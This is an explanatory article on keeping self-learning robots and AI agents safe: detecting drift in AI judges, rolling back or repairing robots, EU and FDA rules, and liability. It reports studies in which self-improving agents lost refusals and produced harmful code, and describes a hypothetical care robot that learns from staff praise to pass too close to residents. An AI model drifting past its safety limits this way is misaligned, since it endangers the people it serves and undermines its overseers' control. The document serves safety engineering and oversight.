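Li mixes a fixed set of old examples with permanent human ratings into the new items that an AI judge scores. The product can't affect these examples, so if the judge starts scoring them differently, the judge has changed. In one experiment, the company behind the judge had released a new model that scored slightly more generously. With 200 old examples, one inserted after every five new items, the method detected this change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, and never attributed the change to the product.

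The method is less reliable with few old examples. When Li made the judge artificially harsher and used only 50 old examples, one after every 20 items, the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. The product's alarm went off before the method had enough evidence that the judge had changed.

The same approach should work with people, though Li tested it only on AI judges. Engineers could mix recordings from the robot's first month into each review session without labeling them. If reviewers originally rated 30% of these recordings as too close but now rate only 20% that way, a similar fall in complaints about the current robot isn't evidence that it has improved. Reviewers may remember recordings, so the set has to be large, and different people should see different parts of it.

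A shift in human standards can be justified. People may learn from experience that a robot can safely pass closer than they first thought, and Li notes that the old ratings need refreshing if the standard changes. In that case, someone with the authority to change the limit should do so openly, after comparing the early recordings with the current ones.

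## Undoing a bad change and answering for it

Suppose a monitoring chart triggers an alarm because a household robot has been breaking its speed limit near people more and more often. Engineers should pause the robot's learning before they restore the old version, because its next update may change the weights they need to examine. If the robot is part of a fleet, the fault may also spread to other homes.

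### From the alarm to the restart

The first step is to stop all learning, including writing to the memory store and sending recordings to the shared pool. The company should also hold back new versions from the rest of the fleet. The robot can still load the dishwasher using what it already knows, so a pause in learning does little harm. The software can therefore pause learning after every alarm, even though some alarms will be false.

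Next, engineers limit what the robot does. They can halve the speed cap in the motor controller, but a robot that has been handing children the wrong objects should stop handing things to anyone. If engineers can't find a limit that contains the fault, the robot should withdraw safely and shut down. A care home needs staff who can then take over, because residents still need water and medicine.

Before anyone restarts the robot or replaces its software, engineers should copy the weights, any added module, the memory store, the settings, the update log and the recordings from around each violation. A restart would erase the current session, which may contain the cause.

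To find out when the change began, engineers can search the saved versions by halves. With 64 versions, they test the 32nd. If it is healthy, they look among the later ones, and if not, among the earlier ones. Six tests find the first bad version. Suppose the fault raised the violation rate from 1% to 6%. With 150 trials per version, and five or more violations counting as bad, each test gives the right answer at least 95% of the time. The whole search takes 900 trials, or seven and a half hours on one robot at 30 seconds each. But the chance that all six answers are right could be as low as

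$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74$$

so engineers should retest the versions on either side of the suspect with more trials. Slow drift has no single bad update to find. In that case, they should look for the last version that still passes a full evaluation.

The same method works on a memory store. Engineers switch off half of the entries, see whether the fault disappears, and repeat the test on the half that causes it. Fifteen tests are enough for 20,000 entries if a single entry is responsible.

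Engineers can then roll the robot back or repair it, and test it against every fixed limit. They should repeat the tests in a second place and again a few weeks later, in case the old habit returns. They should restart learning last, after the robot has worked for a while without it. Otherwise, if a second alarm went off, they would not know whether the repair had failed or new learning had caused another fault.

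### Deleting a memory, restoring a model

If one memory entry caused the fault, engineers can delete it quickly, and the robot keeps everything else it has learned. But they also have to look for copies. An agent that turns its experiences into general strategies may keep the strategy after someone deletes the experience, and a shared store may have passed the entry to other robots.

If many harmless entries together caused the fault, engineers may have to clear the whole store, which could also make the robot worse at its job. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent rarely produced harmful code when it worked without its stored strategies, but it also fixed fewer bugs. It fixed 23 of 50 without them and 30 with them.

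Engineers can't reliably delete a single lesson from the weights, so they usually have to restore an older copy. This also discards later learning, which can include changes that made the robot safer. For example, a robot that had learned to brake earlier as its brakes wore would go back to braking too late. If the account holder had lengthened the hallway pause since the copy was saved, engineers would have to apply that change again.

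Restoring only part of the model keeps more of the new learning than restoring all of it, but recovers less of the old performance. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* tested partial restoration in simulation with the model Pi0, after it had learned a new task and become worse at the previous one. The researchers restored either the part that interprets images and language or the part that generates movement. Both versions did better on the previous task than the fully updated model but worse than the original. Restoring the image and language part helped more.

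A restored robot can also learn the same fault again, because it returns to the same home and owner, and the training pool may still contain recordings of it moving quickly past the child. Engineers therefore have to remove those recordings, check the replay buffer for them, and correct the reward or how the robot handles praise before learning restarts.

Another of Shao and colleagues' experiments suggests that filtering out bad recordings may not be enough. They collected the correct solutions from a self-trained Absolute-Zero coding model, then trained the original model, as it was before self-training, to imitate them. The resulting model responded safely to 52.25% of harmful requests, compared with 63.5% for the self-trained model. The solutions contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a content filter would have let them all through. This was a single comparison on one model, but it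 is a reason to be wary of restoring an old version and then training it to imitate the log of past successes so that it catches up quickly.

### How much repairs have restored

When a rollback would lose too much, engineers can try to repair the current version. Shao and colleagues tested repairs on three kinds of system. They gave a self-trained Absolute-Zero model further training on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety. They instructed the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules and to make its own decisions. The third system was a *workflow*, a software-optimized sequence of steps for writing code. One step chose among three attempts and tended to pick the most detailed, which was sometimes the most harmful. The researchers instructed that step to avoid unsafe solutions.

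| System and measure | Before learning | After learning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trained model: safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Agent with memory: refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with memory: harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimized workflow: refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the repairs restored the original level. The self-trained model came closest, recovering about 70% of what it had lost. On its test of 400 requests, that was a net gain of 13, which left it five short of where it began. Those numbers are too small to show how well the method would work elsewhere.

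The instruction about memories recovered just over a quarter of the lost refusals, and the agent's success at fixing bugs stayed at 60% on the 50 test cases. In the separate experiment with misleading histories, the instruction cut unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. It's worth adding because it has almost no downside, but a robot that still makes the unsafe choice about half the time isn't ready to return to service. Shao and colleagues say that the instruction treats the symptoms.

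Skills seem easier to recover. In the simulated robot study, the researchers also retrained Pi0 on tasks it seemed to have forgotten, starting with the image-and-language part in its state after later training. Pi0 regained its earlier peak performance in 6.2% to 10.5% of the original training steps, depending on the set of tasks. A small policy without pretraining needed 33% to 187%. Pi0 had evidently kept much of what it needed for the old tasks, even though it could no longer perform them well.

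No published experiment seems to have shown this for a robot's constraints. The study measured only task success. Its retraining also used all of each task's original data, which a maker may not have kept for a rare situation such as a child in the hallway. The closest evidence comes from language models, where Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples.

Fast recovery could also work against the repair. If a pretrained model keeps traces of skills it seems to have lost, it may also keep traces of a bad habit that engineers have trained away. A robot that once learned to rush past people might then relearn the habit from far less praise than the first time. Engineers could test for this before release by training a copy of the repaired robot on examples of fast passes that earn praise, and counting how many it takes to bring the habit back.

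### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), deals most directly with machines that learn. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, which advises manufacturers on machine safety.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer's risk assessment has to set the limits of a machine's safety functions and cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. In effect, the regulation requires the fixed entries in a robot's constraint register.

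The European Union adds rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety decisions, which must be kept for a year. A log of interventions and of uploaded versions of the safety software must be kept for five years. A robot that changes its own weights doesn't obviously "upload" anything, so it is unclear whether the five-year rule covers such changes. A separate rule requires machines to collect evidence of any modification to their installed software.

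Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behavior. The term could cover only robots that learn in the home, or also those that learn through company releases.

An outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving behavior, according to a European Parliament summary. This applies when the part that learns performs a safety function. A maker that keeps the robot's speed cap in a separate, fixed controller may therefore avoid the extra assessment. This is a good incentive because that design is also safer.

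The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Providers don't need a new assessment for changes they planned and documented at the first one. They must also monitor the system's performance throughout its life.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, stopped the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery, which includes most robots. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on feedback loops, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reports. The rule on planned changes isn't on that list, but the Machinery Regulation has a similar one. It counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan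 it and it creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to require certain new protective measures.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses listed in the act itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

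The European Union also dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template under the AI Act. By 2 September 2027, the Commission will publish guidance that includes a voluntary template.

Some home robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that carries hot pans is a household appliance. A robot in a care home is less likely to be excluded, because it isn't for domestic use.

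### Robot safety standards

Technical standards supply many of the details that laws leave out. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their work alongside people. ISO has also begun work on ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance, as most humanoids do. These standards are mainly about physical hazards such as collisions, falls and failed stops. An inspection against one of them applies only to the version of the robot that was inspected.

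The bodies writing standards for the AI Act missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay also affects robot makers, who may use these standards to show that they comply until machinery has AI standards of its own.

### Approving changes in advance

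The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The system covers only medical devices, which may include some care robots.

A manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The plan describes each change and gives a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks decided in advance. It also assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, separately and together. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's guidance allows automatic updates and changes that differ between sites.

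The FDA's approach is stricter than the EU's exemption for changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. Under the EU exemption, a manufacturer could argue that it planned for its robot to learn from praise, and so planned whatever the robot learned. That argument is harder to make under the FDA's approach, because the manufacturer has to specify the change and the test. But the FDA's approach suits open-ended learning less well, since nobody can list everything a household might teach a robot. A manufacturer can still set bounds on what may change and require every update to stay within them.

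### A change plan for a care robot

The following plan is for a robot that carries drinks and trays in a care home. The numbers are illustrative.

| What may change | Bounds | Tests before use | New approval needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and order of rounds | Mapped corridors and shared rooms, at least 0.5 m from residents | 3,000 simulated rounds, then a supervised week | Bedrooms or another building |
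| Grip on cups and trays | Listed objects, force up to 20 newtons | 300 grips per object | Medicine, hot liquids or contact with a person |
| Speed within a meter of residents | 0.20 to 0.30 m/s | 300 passes by a moving dummy | Any higher speed |
| Braking, as the brakes wear | Full stop within 20 cm when someone steps out | 50 stops with a full tray | A longer stopping distance |

The plan does not allow learning to change how the robot responds to "stop", whom it gives medicine to, or the tests. It also names the version to restore if an update fails and the person who can order the rollback at night.

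Each update has to pass the tests for all four rows, because changes that are safe separately may be unsafe together. If the robot moves at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and slows at a rate *a*, its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a robot reacts in 0.2 seconds. At 0.25 m/s, with new brakes that slow it by 0.5 m/s each second, it stops in about 11 cm. If it learns to move at 0.30 m/s, it needs 15 cm. If the brakes wear until they slow it by only 0.3 m/s each second, it also needs about 15 cm at the old speed. With both the higher speed and the worn brakes, it needs 21 cm and exceeds the stopping-distance limit, although its speed is still within bounds.

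The maker and the care home should also agree on what counts as passing. Even 300 clean passes are consistent with a violation rate of about 1%, so monitoring should continue. If an update fails and engineers want to relax a bound or a pass mark, they should have to seek approval again.

The FDA won't review such a plan unless the robot is a medical device, but the care home can still make it part of the purchase contract.

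### Who answers for what the robot learned

Suppose the night staff often praise the robot for finishing its rounds quickly. Over 14 months it learns to pass closer to people, and then it knocks a resident over. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that such cases are hard to attribute, because the harm could have come from the original training, the later learning or both. Liability rules tend to assume that someone made an identifiable decision, but nobody decided that the robot should pass closer to people.

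The strongest case for liability is against the manufacturer, which chose to let the robot learn from praise and could have kept praise from affecting a safety limit. The Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous changes during learning supports this, since it is a requirement for the machine's design. So does the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm it causes.

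The care home, as the operator, is responsible for what it controls. If it ignored alarms, skipped required tests or used the robot in bedrooms that the plan excluded, it should share the blame. It could also take on the manufacturer's duties. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer of the modified machine, except private people who modify their own machines for their own use. For high-risk products still directly under the AI Act, such as some medical devices, the European Union now requires the original provider to help a company that takes over its role in this way by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. This requirement doesn't apply if the provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

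The staff who praised the robot are the least responsible. They thanked it for being quick, and probably had no way to know what it would learn from that. They would be more responsible if they had deliberately taught it to ignore residents or had disabled a sensor. A nurse who saw the robot brush past people for weeks and didn't report it would fall in between, but the nurse's fault would be failing to report a danger, as it would be with a loose handrail.

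To test whether the praise mattered, engineers could train 20 copies of the original robot on the care home's log and another 20 on the same log with the praise removed. If 17 of the first group learned to pass too closely and one of the second did, praise would be a likely cause. But this would do little to establish who was at fault, since the manufacturer could have run the same experiment before selling the robot.

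The resident's family may find it hard to get the evidence. The European Union requires the safety records only so that manufacturers can show authorities that a machine complies, and this requirement gives the family no right to see them. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, but some of it may no longer exist by then. The robot's behavior began to change 14 months before the fall, and the law requires records of its safety decisions to be kept for only 12 months. A care home can ask for longer storage when it buys the robot.
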